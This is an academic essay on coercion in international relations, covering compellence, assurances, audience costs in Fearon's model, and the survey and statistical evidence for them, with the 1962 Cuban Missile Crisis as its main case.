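# Audience costs, face-saving and secret side deals in yielding to coercion

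## Coercion, demands and the people who watch a leader yield

In October 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended the Cuban Missile Crisis by announcing that he would dismantle the nuclear missiles he had placed in Cuba and ship them home, as the United States had publicly demanded. The night before, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, Attorney General Robert Kennedy had secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would soon remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey too, but that this could not be part of any public settlement. The world therefore saw Khrushchev yield without seeing this American concession, and the puzzle is why he accepted the bargain in that form.

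Scholars of international relations treat such episodes as cases of coercion. A state that gives in to a threat loses the thing demanded. Its leader may also lose an election, the loyalty of his colleagues or an ally once others see him give in. This further loss, the cost of yielding, is separate from the value of the concession, and diplomats work hard to reduce it.

### Threats and promises

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) defines coercion as convincing a target, through threats, to bend to one's will. By this definition, a library that fines late borrowers is coercing them. Between states, the coercer makes the threat and the target receives it. Coercion differs from brute force because it needs the target's cooperation. An army can seize an island by force, but a threat meant to make the target's troops leave an island works only if their government orders them out.

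Deterrence uses a threat to keep a target from acting, as when President Kennedy publicly warned on 4 September 1962 against bringing offensive weapons into Cuba. Compellence uses a threat to make a target do something or undo something it has done, as when Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev on 22 October demanding that he dismantle the missile bases, and backed the demand with a naval blockade he called a quarantine. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment* because English had no good opposite to "deterrence". In *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, Kennedy (1962) reminded Khrushchev of the September warning and the Soviet assurances that followed it. The warning failed, in Schelling's view because part of it was unclear or not believable, and Kennedy then had to compel Khrushchev to remove the missiles.

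Compelling a state to act is harder than deterring it. A state that deters can set its tripwire and wait indefinitely while the other side decides whether to cross. A state that compels has to start something and keep it going until the target responds. It needs a deadline, and it has to be able to stop when the target complies. It must also make clear how much is enough, since a demand to "go back", unlike "stop where you are", raises the question of how far. Schelling gives an example from June 1945 that avoided most of these difficulties. French forces under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley, a province in northern Italy, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The pressure grew by itself, nobody had to shoot, and the French, who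 knew what would end it, withdrew.

A deterrent or compellent threat works only alongside an assurance, the coercer's promise that a target which complies will not suffer the harm or face further demands. "One more step and I shoot" stops an intruder only if he believes he will not be shot if he stands still. A deterrent assurance becomes more credible over time, because each day that the intruder stays put and nobody shoots confirms the promise. A compellent assurance has no such record, because a target told to move back a mile cannot know in advance whether the coercer will then ask for a second mile.

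Pauly argues that the steps that make a coercer's threat more believable also make its promise to withhold punishment less believable, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. A target may expect punishment even after it complies because the coercer may have other demands, a second coercer may punish it regardless, or the concession may reveal facts that invite new threats. In Iraq in the 1990s, one of Pauly's cases, Saddam Hussein came to think that no amount of compliance would end the economic pressure on him, and told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In Libya, another of the cases, Muammar Qaddafi suspected throughout his negotiations with Washington and London that they meant to disarm him and attack anyway. He gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after they had worked hard to reassure him, and eight years later American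 and British air power helped to topple him. Pauly's evidence comes from four disputes over nuclear programmes, so it shows how targets reason better than it shows how often such fears decide the outcome.

The last term is resolve, the willingness to bear the costs of a conflict rather than concede. Finland showed it in 1939 when it fought a far stronger Soviet Union. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that scholars measure resolve differently. Some use the greatest risk of a bargaining breakdown that a state will accept, while others use its readiness to endure costs. By either measure, a weak state can have more resolve than a strong one.

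### Why compliance with a demand is visible

A government that obeys a deterrent threat does nothing, so it rarely has to explain itself. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, an island off its coast that its Nationalist enemies held. The Soviet Union could keep insisting that it had never meant to conquer Western Europe, and, as Schelling remarks, nobody can be sure. If the threat comes early enough, the target may never have formed the plan and so have no decision to reverse.

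A government that obeys a compellent threat has to act, soon after the threat and in the way the coercer specified, so Khrushchev could not plausibly claim that he had been about to remove the missiles anyway. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, which the Soviet news agency TASS released in English, Khrushchev (1962) disputed Kennedy's label for the missiles by calling them "the weapons you describe as offensive", but he still had to remove them.

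Schelling uses Guantánamo, the American naval base in Cuba, to show that the same concession can look different depending on what prompts it. If the Americans had left when Fidel Castro turned off the base's water, everyone would have seen it as submission. If an earthquake had dried up the supply, they could have called the base uneconomical and gone home. A threat can therefore make it harder to do what it demands. Schelling thought that the American bombing of North Vietnam gave its government a stronger reason to stop supporting the Vietcong, the insurgents in the South, but also made stopping harder, because any step in that direction would now look like surrender. When the added difficulty outweighs the added pressure, the threat makes compliance less likely.

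Some coercers want the target to yield visibly. Schelling had no doubt that Kennedy wanted conspicuous compliance in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, to teach the Soviet government the risks of ventures like placing missiles in Cuba.

This argument rests on examples, several of them imaginary. It fits the wider record, since Downes and Glaser (2024) note in *Compelling with the Bomb* that empirical studies have found compellence harder than deterrence. But deadlines and unclear demands also make compellence harder, so comparing success rates cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the visibility of yielding. Successful deterrence is also hard to count because it leaves few traces.

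### The audiences

Who is watching matters because audiences differ in what they can do to a leader. Voters can remove him at the next election, but only for what they know about. Theories of audience costs, the penalties a leader faces at home for making a public threat and then abandoning it, usually start with voters. Kennedy had to consider voters, while Khrushchev had to consider his colleagues in the Soviet leadership.

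Ruling elites can remove a leader between elections or without any. When the Soviet leadership deposed Khrushchev in October 1964, Dmitry Polyansky, a member of its top body, prepared a report on his failures abroad, *The Polyansky Report on Khrushchev's Mistakes in Foreign Policy, October 1964* (1964). He charged that Khrushchev's recklessness in the Cuban missile crisis had forced the country to accept every condition the United States dictated, including humiliating inspections of Soviet ships, and that this had damaged the prestige of the country, the party and the armed forces. He added that Khrushchev went on describing his defeat as a victory. The report is an indictment written by the winning side two years after the crisis, and Khrushchev's colleagues had many other complaints. It shows that they could use a public retreat against him, but not that the retreat caused his removal.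 According to his son Sergei, in Time's *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, Khrushchev answered that the leadership had made all these decisions collectively.

The military can carry out a coup or decline to prevent one. The Soviet armed forces declined to prevent one in 1964. *The Soviet Union under Brezhnev* describes a plot that involved the party, the state bureaucracy and the secret police, while the military backed neither side. In Pakistan, the army carried out the coup itself. In July 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, under pressure from President Clinton, agreed to announce a withdrawal from Kargil in the disputed region of Kashmir, according to Bruce Riedel's recollections in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The army overthrew him in October. According to an account from Harvard's Belfer Center, the immediate trigger was Sharif's attempt to dismiss the army chief, Pervez Musharraf,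 so the coup shows what an army can do to a civilian leader but is only weak evidence that the army was punishing him for the withdrawal.

Allies can obstruct a settlement or stop relying on the state that made it. In *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*, Khrushchev (1962) presented the outcome as a gain for Cuba, since Kennedy had guaranteed that neither the United States nor its allies would invade. In *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev*, written the same day, Castro (1962) restated his opposition to any inspection of Cuban territory, although Kennedy's terms called for the United Nations to supervise the removal of the weapons. Polyansky reported that the Cubans saw the withdrawal as abandonment. Documents published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, also connect the crisis with the origins of North Korea's policy of self-reliance in defence.

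The coercer also watches a leader yield, and it may respond by demanding more. After Khrushchev's announcement, Kennedy lifted the quarantine only on 20 November, once the Soviet Union had agreed to remove its Il-28 bombers from Cuba as well. Washington could fairly say that the bombers fell under its original demand for the removal of all offensive weapons, but a target in Khrushchev's position could as easily see a second demand made after he had met the first. Sometimes a concession makes the next demand easier to press. Pauly notes that Czechoslovakia gave up its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland in 1938.

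Rivals outside a crisis can also exploit a retreat. During the Cuban missile crisis, Mao's China was competing with Moscow to lead the communist world. Karol (1963), in *Fidel, Mao and Nikita*, described Chinese propaganda that used the crisis to persuade Latin American revolutionaries that Khrushchev was not a reliable friend.

### Why a nuclear-armed target can refuse

A simple inequality shows where these losses enter a target's decision. Let V be the value of the thing demanded, Y the cost of yielding, and H the harm threatened. Let p be the chance that the coercer inflicts the harm if the target refuses, and q the chance that it does so even if the target complies. Complying is then the better choice when

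V + Y < (p − q) × H

Severe and believable threats raise the right-hand side, and weak assurances lower it. A nuclear-armed target can refuse even a much stronger coercer because it keeps p low. To carry out a grave threat, the coercer would have to risk nuclear retaliation, and it may judge that few demands are worth that. The target needs only enough retaliatory power to make the coercer doubt that the demand is worth the risk, even if it could not win or do equal damage. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* separates threats that persuade by themselves from threats that a government has to make persuasive and threats that are bound to look like bluffs, and offers the national boundary as a very tentative first guide to which is which. A threat to risk nuclear retaliation over something far from the coercer's own territory is hard to make persuasive. When p is small, the terms on the left need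 not be large to tip the choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that H is 100, p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, which makes the right-hand side 20. A target that values the concession at 14 will refuse if yielding costs its leader another 10 and accept if it costs him 4. A target that values the concession at 30 will refuse even if yielding costs its leader nothing.

The historical record supports the first half of this argument fairly well. Pauly cites a finding that stronger coercers get what they demand only 36 percent of the time, and estimates for American threats range from 18 to 31 percent, depending on the counting method. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to compel a target, and found that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. In later work they found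 that a bigger arsenal does not help against a nuclear-armed target. Matthew Kroenig disagrees. In his data on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with more warheads wins more often.

Downes and Glaser think both camps have counted the wrong cases, because most of the episodes in these datasets involved no nuclear threat. They count only ten nuclear threats to compel a target since 1945, which is too few to settle much. Three of them plausibly worked: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban crisis, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. Two of those three were against nuclear-armed targets, so such targets do sometimes yield, although on Downes and Glaser's reading both sides achieved some success in Cuba. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, the journal version of the paper, keeps their explanation for the mixed results. States that care little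 about the stake drop out before a crisis becomes grave. Those that remain are well matched, and nobody can predict the winner from the size of their arsenals.

A coercer cannot count on a larger threat to move such a target, but it might still be able to reduce the penalty the target's leader would face for complying. Scholars disagree about whether publics punish leaders who back down, and the penalty for abandoning one's own threat may differ from the penalty for giving in to someone else's. Leaders who never face an election may escape both, or may face more dangerous audiences. It is also unclear how far secrecy, a mediator or a well-chosen phrase can reduce the penalty while the main concession stays the same, and whether the hidden half of the 1962 bargain did this for Khrushchev or chiefly protected Kennedy. The answers bear on the untested question of whether a nuclear-armed state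 would accept the demands of an AI leader, meaning a state whose AI systems are clearly ahead of its rivals', if it could do so without appearing to surrender.

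## Audience costs: the penalty for abandoning a public threat

A leader has reason to threaten to fight over an issue whether or not he is willing to, since an opponent who believes him may give way. The opponent therefore learns little from the threat about whether the leader would fight. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon argued that a public threat can carry information if the leader who makes it would face an audience cost, a penalty at home for backing down. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) traces the idea to Schelling's work of 1960, but Fearon turned it into a formal model with testable predictions.

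### Fearon's model

Two leaders are in a public dispute over a prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment each can attack, quit or escalate, which here means continuing the confrontation. If either attacks before the other quits, there is a war, and each leader bears a net cost of war, w, which already accounts for the chance of winning. If one leader quits, the other takes the prize and the quitter incurs an audience cost that has been growing since the dispute began. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) restates the model with this penalty written as c × t, where t is the time elapsed and c is the rate at which the penalty grows. Each leader knows his own cost of war, but only the range of costs his opponent might have.

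Fearon assumes that the penalty grows over time, and Özyurt offers a reason. The longer a leader holds to a hard line, the more people at home and abroad he convinces of his resolve, and the more he loses by backing down.

Each leader prefers quitting to war while c × t is less than w, and prefers war once it is greater. A threat that was a bluff in the first week can therefore be sincere by the third, even though the prize and the armies have not changed.

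Suppose leader A would lose 40 units by going to war, and his penalty for backing down grows by 5 units a day. The penalty equals his loss from war on day 8, and after that he would rather fight than back down. Leader B would also lose 40 units by going to war, but his penalty grows by only 2 units a day, so he doesn't reach the same point until day 20.

If both leaders know all these numbers, B quits immediately. He can see that A will never quit after day 8, and that he himself would then quit at a cost of 16 rather than fight at a cost of 40. A can see this too, so A has no reason to give up before day 8. Since B is going to quit anyway, he does best to quit on day 0, when it costs him nothing. Although war would hurt both leaders equally, A wins the prize because his audience costs rise faster.

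In a real crisis neither leader knows what war would cost the other. Suppose instead that each leader's cost of war is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100, and that the prize is worth 20 to each. The two penalties still grow by 5 and 2 a day. In equilibrium, where neither leader could do better by changing only his own strategy, nobody quits after day 10, when A's penalty has reached 50 and B's has reached 20. A never quits if war would cost him less than 50. Otherwise he is bluffing and quits before day 10. The threshold for B is 20.

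At the start, B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A will never quit, and A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B will never quit. Each day a leader stays in the crisis makes it more likely that he is one who will never quit. After day 10 all the bluffers have quit, so if both leaders are still in the crisis, they will fight.

A bluffer stays in only while the other side is likely enough to quit first. Each extra day adds 5 to A's penalty and only 2 to B's, so A needs a higher chance that B will quit to make waiting worthwhile. In equilibrium, B therefore quits at a faster rate, about 25 percent a day at the start against 10 percent for A. B also has a 30 percent chance of quitting immediately. With these figures, B backs down in about 70 percent of crises, A backs down in about 20 percent, and the other 10 percent end in war.

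Fearon concluded from the model that measures of military strength and national interest that everyone can see have no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun, because leaders took them into account when they decided whether to enter it. From then on, the outcome depends on whose audience costs are larger. Fearon expected democracies to have larger audience costs and therefore to back down less often than other states.

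Özyurt showed that this advantage depends on where resolve comes from. In his version some leaders will never back down whatever war would cost them, for example because they believe that politicians at home would refuse to ratify a retreat. Let z be the chance that a leader is of this kind, and v the value of the prize. The side whose penalty grows faster then has the advantage only when

v / w > z / (1 − z)

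With a prize of 20 and a war cost of 40, the left-hand side is one half, so the side with the slower-growing penalty gains the advantage once z is above one third. Bluffers on that side quit at a higher rate, so if it has still not quit after several days, its opponent becomes convinced sooner that it never will. Özyurt also found that a penalty that is high from the first day always helps a leader, and that only rapid growth in the penalty can hurt him.

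Özyurt offers the result as one reason leaders make firm public threats in some crises and avoid them in others. President George H. W. Bush explicitly threatened Iraq over Kuwait in 1990, but he and his successor, Bill Clinton, stayed vague about Bosnia. That contrast is consistent with the result, but Özyurt's paper is mathematical and does not test this explanation against simpler ones, such as neither president wanting to fight in Bosnia.

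### Tying hands and sinking costs

Audience costs are one of two ways a leader can make a threat believable. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying one's hands from sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty he will face only if he fails to follow through, such as the audience costs of breaking a public vow. He sinks costs by immediately spending money that he cannot recover whatever happens next, for example to mobilise troops.

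A loses nothing by making a vow if B gives way, but the vow makes quitting worse for him, so he comes to prefer war sooner. Suppose A instead spends 10 on moving troops that make no difference to the fighting. He has lost the 10 whether he quits or fights, so war still becomes the better choice on day 8. The spending is informative because a leader who valued the prize at 5 would not have spent 10 to pursue it. In Fearon's 1997 models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

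Real mobilisations seldom fit only one category. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) pointed out that a government pays for mobilisation whatever the outcome, but also improves its chance of winning if war comes. If A's mobilisation lowers his cost of war from 40 to 30, he starts to prefer war to quitting after day 6 instead of after day 8. Bluffing becomes possible again in Slantchev's model, which includes both effects, so an opponent who sees troops on the border cannot be sure that their government means to fight. Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba also fit both categories. It used ships and crews from the first day, and because Kennedy had announced it publicly, calling it off with the missiles still in place would have been a visible retreat.

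In *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), a companion to his original article, Fearon mentions the suggestion that threats that tie a leader's hands be called "bridge burning" signals, after the general who destroys his own line of retreat. He adds that the opponent may be unsure whether the bridge has really burned.

### What has to be true for a threat to work this way

Fearon's model assumes that the penalty exists. In practice, a threat creates this penalty only if the public notices the retreat, dislikes the inconsistency and can punish the leader for it, and the opponent sees all this.

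The public can recognise a retreat only if the leader made the threat openly and in definite terms. A leader who warns of "serious consequences" can later claim that whatever he did was what he had meant. People must also hear about the retreat from someone other than the leader. Potter and Baum (2014) argue in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* that this depends on having enough major parties for some of them to expose the retreat, and on public access to the mass media that carry the complaint. In their statistical tests, leaders of countries with both features did better with their threats. They conclude that democracies' threats are not automatically credible.

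Voters who dislike the inconsistency object to the broken threat itself, not only to how the crisis turned out. If they would have been equally angry had the leader never got involved, the threat adds nothing to his penalty. Tomz describes three views of how voters react. Some scholars expect disapproval, because backing down damages the country's reputation or suggests incompetence. Others expect indifference, because citizens care only about the result or understand that a bluff can be a sensible gamble. A third group expects voters to reward a leader for trying before he conceded. Surveys and case studies have since tested these views, with mixed results.

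Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, argues that voters use the outcome of a crisis to judge their leader's ability, so a leader who breaks a commitment harms his chances of re-election. Ashworth and Ramsay (2024), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, work out which rule for keeping or dismissing a leader would serve citizens best. Under that rule, a leader who starts a crisis and backs down is always more likely to lose office than one who left things alone. Whether he should also be more likely to lose office than a leader who goes to war depends on the cost of war. When war is very costly, punishing retreat more heavily than war strengthens the leader's bargaining position, and in their model no war then occurs. When war is less costly, citizens do better to punish war more heavily than retreat, because leaders tend to be too willing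 to fight. In Fearon's argument, a threat ties a leader's hands only when retreat would hurt him more than fighting, so rational voters would create the necessary penalty in some crises but not in others.

An audience can punish a leader only if it can remove him or make him less able to govern. Elections let voters do this at little risk to themselves. Without free elections, people who want to remove a leader have to coordinate and may suffer if they fail. How hard this is varies a great deal between authoritarian governments. The leader must also expect the punishment when he decides whether to back down, because a penalty he doesn't foresee can't deter him.

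Audience costs make a threat more credible only if the opponent, looking at a foreign country, can tell that its leader would face them. In Tomz's simple model, A threatens, B concedes or resists, and A then fights or backs down. B has reason to concede only if it believes that A would find backing down worse than war. Suppose that war would cost A 40 and backing down would cost it 50, so that A will fight. If B thinks that backing down would cost A only 30, it thinks the threat is a bluff, resists, and gets a war that it might have conceded to avoid. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found in a survey experiment that members of the Israeli parliament took both tied hands and sunk costs as signs of resolve. This is some evidence that leaders understand such signals, but legislators who face voters themselves may read them more easily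 than a dictator's advisers would.

### When both leaders commit in public

A public commitment helps a leader by making retreat unattractive to him, so if both leaders commit themselves, neither may be willing to retreat. In the example above, war follows in 10 percent of crises. If B's penalty also grows by 5 a day, B no longer has any reason to give way at the outset, neither leader backs down after about 7 days, and the chance of war rises to about 13 percent. If both penalties grew by 2 a day, the chance of war would be the same, but the leaders would have about 18 days in which to back down. Under these assumptions, the risk of war depends on how evenly matched the two penalties are, and how fast they grow determines how long the leaders have to find a way out.

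In each of these wars, both leaders would have done better to quit on day 0, when they would have lost only the prize. Each stayed in because the other might have quit first, and by the time he learned that the other would not, his own penalty for backing down was too high.

Governments can become unable to back down even without making speeches. In the 1750s France and Britain sent expeditions into the disputed Ohio River Valley and built forts there to support their claims, without meaning to start a war. Local commanders made decisions that neither government had foreseen, and their forces clashed. Neither government found it possible to back down, and the clash helped to start the Seven Years' War. Because the two governments had committed themselves mainly by occupying land, the case is better evidence of how governments become unable to back down than of fear of a domestic public as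 the reason.

### Why the penalty is seldom observed

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz explained in 2001 why looking at what happened to leaders who made threats and then backed down is a misleading test of the theory. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty try to avoid it, either by making no threat or by carrying out the one they made. The leaders who do back down are mostly those who expected little or no penalty.

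Suppose twenty leaders have made public threats, and each would lose 40 by going to war. Ten of them would face a penalty of 50 for backing down, and the other ten would face a penalty of 5. All their opponents resist, so the first ten go to war and the other ten back down. A historian who studies only the ten retreats will find an average penalty of 5, although the average for all twenty leaders is 27.5. If the first ten were all democrats and the others all autocrats, the historian would also miss the difference between the two groups, since no democrat would have backed down.

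Leaders also select themselves into a crisis when they decide whether to start one. In his companion article, Fearon reasons that when a state obviously cares a great deal about protecting an ally, only a challenger with unusual resolve will threaten that ally. The protector's warnings should therefore fail more often in these cases, despite its strong interest. He tested this and related predictions on 58 cases since 1885 that Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected, in each of which a state warned off a challenger that had threatened a state under its protection. The data supported the predictions fairly well, though the result for one variable was unexpected. The test does not measure audience costs, but it shows that the crises on record are not representative of the threats leaders considered.

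A shortage of punished leaders neither refutes nor supports the theory, because it could result from selection or from audiences not caring. Tomz tried to get around this problem with a survey about invented crises, in which some respondents read about a president who backed down and others about one who stayed out. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (Kurizaki and Whang 2015) used a statistical model of how leaders choose to estimate both the costs they incurred and those they avoided. Survey answers about an imaginary crisis may not predict how people vote, and the accuracy of the statistical estimates depends on the model of choice behind them.

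### Whose retreat the theory covers

Audience costs fall on a leader who abandons his own threat or commitment, not on every leader who concedes something. Fearon's companion article makes this explicit in a four-step model of a crisis. A challenger makes a threat, the defender mobilises or does nothing, the challenger goes ahead or stops, and the defender then fights or gives way. A defender who gives way loses the thing in dispute, but incurs an audience cost only if he had mobilised. This difference is an assumption Fearon built into the model, not a finding.

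Kennedy's position in October 1962 fits the theory well. If he had let the missiles stay, he would have abandoned his September warning in front of American voters. Khrushchev, however, was complying with another government's demand, so he would have incurred an audience cost only to the extent that he had publicly committed himself to keeping the missiles in Cuba. Polyansky's later charge that Khrushchev had accepted American terms did not depend on any such commitment.

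A target can, however, acquire an audience cost during a crisis. If its leader responds to a threat by vowing on television never to withdraw, he faces a penalty for breaking that vow on top of whatever he would already lose by being seen to comply. A coercer that provokes such a vow makes its own demand harder to accept.

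## Evidence for and against audience costs

Researchers have looked for audience costs in opinion surveys, statistical models of how states behave in disputes, and records of real crises. They find these costs easily in surveys but hardly at all in the records.

### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, a researcher can randomly assign whether a hypothetical president backs down, which removes the selection problem. Tomz (2007) ran such an experiment with 1,127 American adults in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. Everyone read that one country sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some then read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he threatened to push the invaders out by force but sent no troops. The invader took over its neighbour in both versions. About a third of respondents disapproved of the president who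 stayed out, and about half disapproved of the one who made the empty threat. Tomz estimates the audience cost as the gap between them, about 16 percentage points.

Readers were randomly assigned to one version, and the invasion ended the same way in both, so the abandoned threat is the best explanation for the gap. Tomz found this gap under a wide range of conditions and throughout the population. It was especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the best chance of influencing a government.

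He also reported that the penalty rose with the level of escalation. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, noticed that the whole increase came after fighting began. A president who backed the threat with a military display and then retreated faced no larger penalty than one who had only made a verbal threat. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which the penalty grows during the crisis, before any fighting.

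Trager and Vavreck suspected that a president's choice of words could raise the penalty for backing down, so they varied how specific the threat was. They also asked about every way a simple crisis can end: the president stays out, wins a concession, backs down, wins a war or loses one. Tomz had compared backing down only with staying out, so his results could not show whether a president would rather fight than back down.

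In two surveys, a president who abandoned a specific threat lost more approval than one who abandoned a vague threat. The penalty could be so large that he would have higher approval if he fought a war he was not going to win. Voters disliked empty threats from presidents of either party, but party mattered a great deal once a president went to war. Democrats kept more approval than Republicans after losing a war. When the opposition in Congress criticised him, a Democratic president sometimes had higher approval if he fought a losing war that achieved nothing than if he stayed out, while a Republican had strong reasons to avoid losing wars. A foreign government trying to judge whether a president will fight would therefore need to follow American party politics as well as his speeches.

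One of Tomz's two presidents broke his word, but he had also threatened war, which the other never did. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the punishment for inconsistency from the punishment for threatening force at all, which they call a belligerence cost. They concluded that earlier experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two punishments depends heavily on whose support the leader relies on.

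Suppose that 60 percent of people approve of a president who stays out, 52 percent approve of one who has just threatened force, and 44 percent approve of one who has abandoned his threat. A researcher who compares only the first and last figures will report an audience cost of 16 points. But 8 of those points are a penalty for making the threat, and the president doesn't recover them by fighting. In Fearon's terms they are a sunk cost. An opponent may infer from them that the president cares about the issue, but they give the president no reason to fight instead of retreating. Only the other 8 points tie his hands, because he loses them by backing down.

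Some of the penalty does seem to be for inconsistency. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) found that people also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, though less severely than one who threatens to enter and then does not. In a survey of 2,235 people in Britain, *Audience Costs Among the British Public* (Davies and Johns, 2013) found a penalty for a prime minister who bluffs, which did not grow as he escalated. A limited use of force reduced the penalty, because respondents thought it more consistent than doing nothing. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) also found substantial disapproval of empty threats in China, which has no competitive national elections.

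### What an invented crisis leaves out

Participants in these survey experiments read about the threat and the retreat a few lines apart. In a real crisis, voters learn about them over days or weeks from news reports and rival politicians, if they follow the crisis at all. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, consider the assumption that voters notice to be the weakest part of the theory. Most citizens know little about foreign policy, and it is unclear how reliably the media inform them of a leader's commitments. These experiments cannot measure how many voters would notice an empty threat, because the researchers tell every participant about it.

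The imaginary president is also less able to defend himself than a real one, who would explain that circumstances had changed or point to something he had won in return. A real president's supporters would have reasons to believe him, and they might care more about the economy than about a foreign invasion.

Public approval also differs from staying in office. Trager and Vavreck discuss research by Chiozza and Goemans on how long real leaders lasted. Democratic leaders who won a concession in a crisis could not expect to stay in office longer than those who fought or stayed out, and those who won a war lasted no longer than those who lost one. Perhaps crises seldom decide elections, or perhaps leaders mostly enter wars they expect to survive politically. Trager and Vavreck suggest another possibility, that many voters dislike even successful threats, which is close to what Kertzer and Brutger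 later called a belligerence cost.

Most of these experiments survey the coercer's own public, but a threat works by changing what the target expects. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, point out that people in the target country may not recognise the penalty the coercer's leader faces. But their study is about the target's citizens, whose views may differ from those of the officials who decide whether to give in.

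### Estimating a penalty that leaders seldom pay

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that the selection problem led some researchers to compare audience costs to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but infer from its effects.

Researchers can use a structural model to infer audience costs from their effects. They write down a game like Fearon's but leave the players' costs and benefits as unknown numbers. For any set of numbers, the game predicts how often each country will threaten, resist and retreat. The researchers then search for the set whose predictions best match what countries did.

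A simplified example shows how the size of the penalty for backing down can be estimated from how rarely leaders do it. Suppose that in each month of a dispute a leader either stands firm or backs down. His choice depends on consequences that everyone can estimate and on private reasons that vary from month to month. In the usual version of these models, the chance that he stands firm divided by the chance that he backs down equals e^d, where d is how much better standing firm is for him on average. If he backs down in half of the months, d is 0. If he backs down in 12 percent of them, d is about 2.

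Suppose that standing firm is worth −2 to both leaders, and that backing down would be worth 0 if nobody punished it. The leader who backs down half the time must then face a penalty of 2, and the leader who backs down 12 percent of the time a penalty of 4, so the estimate is larger for the leader who incurs the penalty less often. He still backs down occasionally because in some months his private reasons outweigh the penalty. The published models are more complicated because each leader's choice also depends on what he expects the other side to do.

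In *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, Kurizaki and Whang applied a model of this type to data on disputes between 1919 and 1939. They found that leaders of various kinds of government face audience costs and that democratic leaders face larger ones. In highly democratic states, these costs could make leaders prefer war to a concession. Targets were also more likely to yield when the coercer's audience costs were larger. Kurizaki and Whang assumed that a country's audience costs vary linearly with its democracy score, so their method could not have identified a very democratic country whose leaders face little punishment.

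Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco dropped that assumption and estimated a separate penalty for each country. In their game, two countries are at peace, in crisis or at war. Each month, both choose a peaceful, threatening or warlike action, and the more hostile choice determines the next month's situation. A country incurs its audience cost when it backs down from the current level of hostility while its opponent maintains or raises it. They applied the game to 179 pairs of countries over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007.

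The estimated penalty for backing down was positive in every country. Democracies had larger penalties than autocracies on average, and most of the ten largest were in democracies. But the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.18 between a country's democracy score and the size of its penalty. The autocracies Turkmenistan and Belarus had large penalties, while those in South Korea, Israel and India were moderate for democracies. South Korea's was about the same as North Korea's. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters in a country with a dangerous rival give their leaders more freedom to avoid a war. Countries with a freer press also tended to have larger penalties, but that relationship was even weaker.

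They then used the fitted game to work out what would happen if one country's penalty grew. They did this separately for each country in a pair, such as India's penalty in its relations with Pakistan and Pakistan's in its relations with India.

| Effect of raising one country's audience cost | Share of cases in which it occurs |
|---|---|
| The country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
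| The country starts more disputes | 81% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
| The two are at peace more of the time in the long run | 65% |

The finding that a country starts more disputes when its leader faces larger audience costs contradicts the expectation in several earlier studies that such leaders would be cautious. In the fitted game, opponents give way more often to a leader who would suffer for retreating, which makes starting a dispute more attractive to him. For the same reason, the opponent starts fewer disputes. The percentages give the share of cases in which an effect has a given direction, not its size.

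The penalty in this model is also broader than the one Fearon described. Either country can incur it, whether or not it made a threat, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco do not try to establish who imposes it. A target that never committed itself but stops resisting first incurs the same penalty as a coercer that abandons a public ultimatum. Their estimates therefore combine audience costs with the penalty for yielding itself. They are good evidence that states suffer a penalty for stopping first, but weaker evidence that voters punish broken threats.

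### Do democracies make better threats?

Earlier statistical studies tested Fearon's expectation that democracies would do better in crises. Gartzke and Lupu list several studies with results in this direction. In one, democratic leaders were less likely to back down, and in another, democracies that started disputes were less likely to meet resistance.

Downes and Sechser (2012) challenged this evidence in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*. They found that the standard dispute datasets contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. The coded outcomes also did not measure whether a threat had worked. When they instead used a dataset of more than 200 compellent threats, which Sechser and Fuhrmann also used, they found that threats from democracies succeeded no more often than threats from other states.

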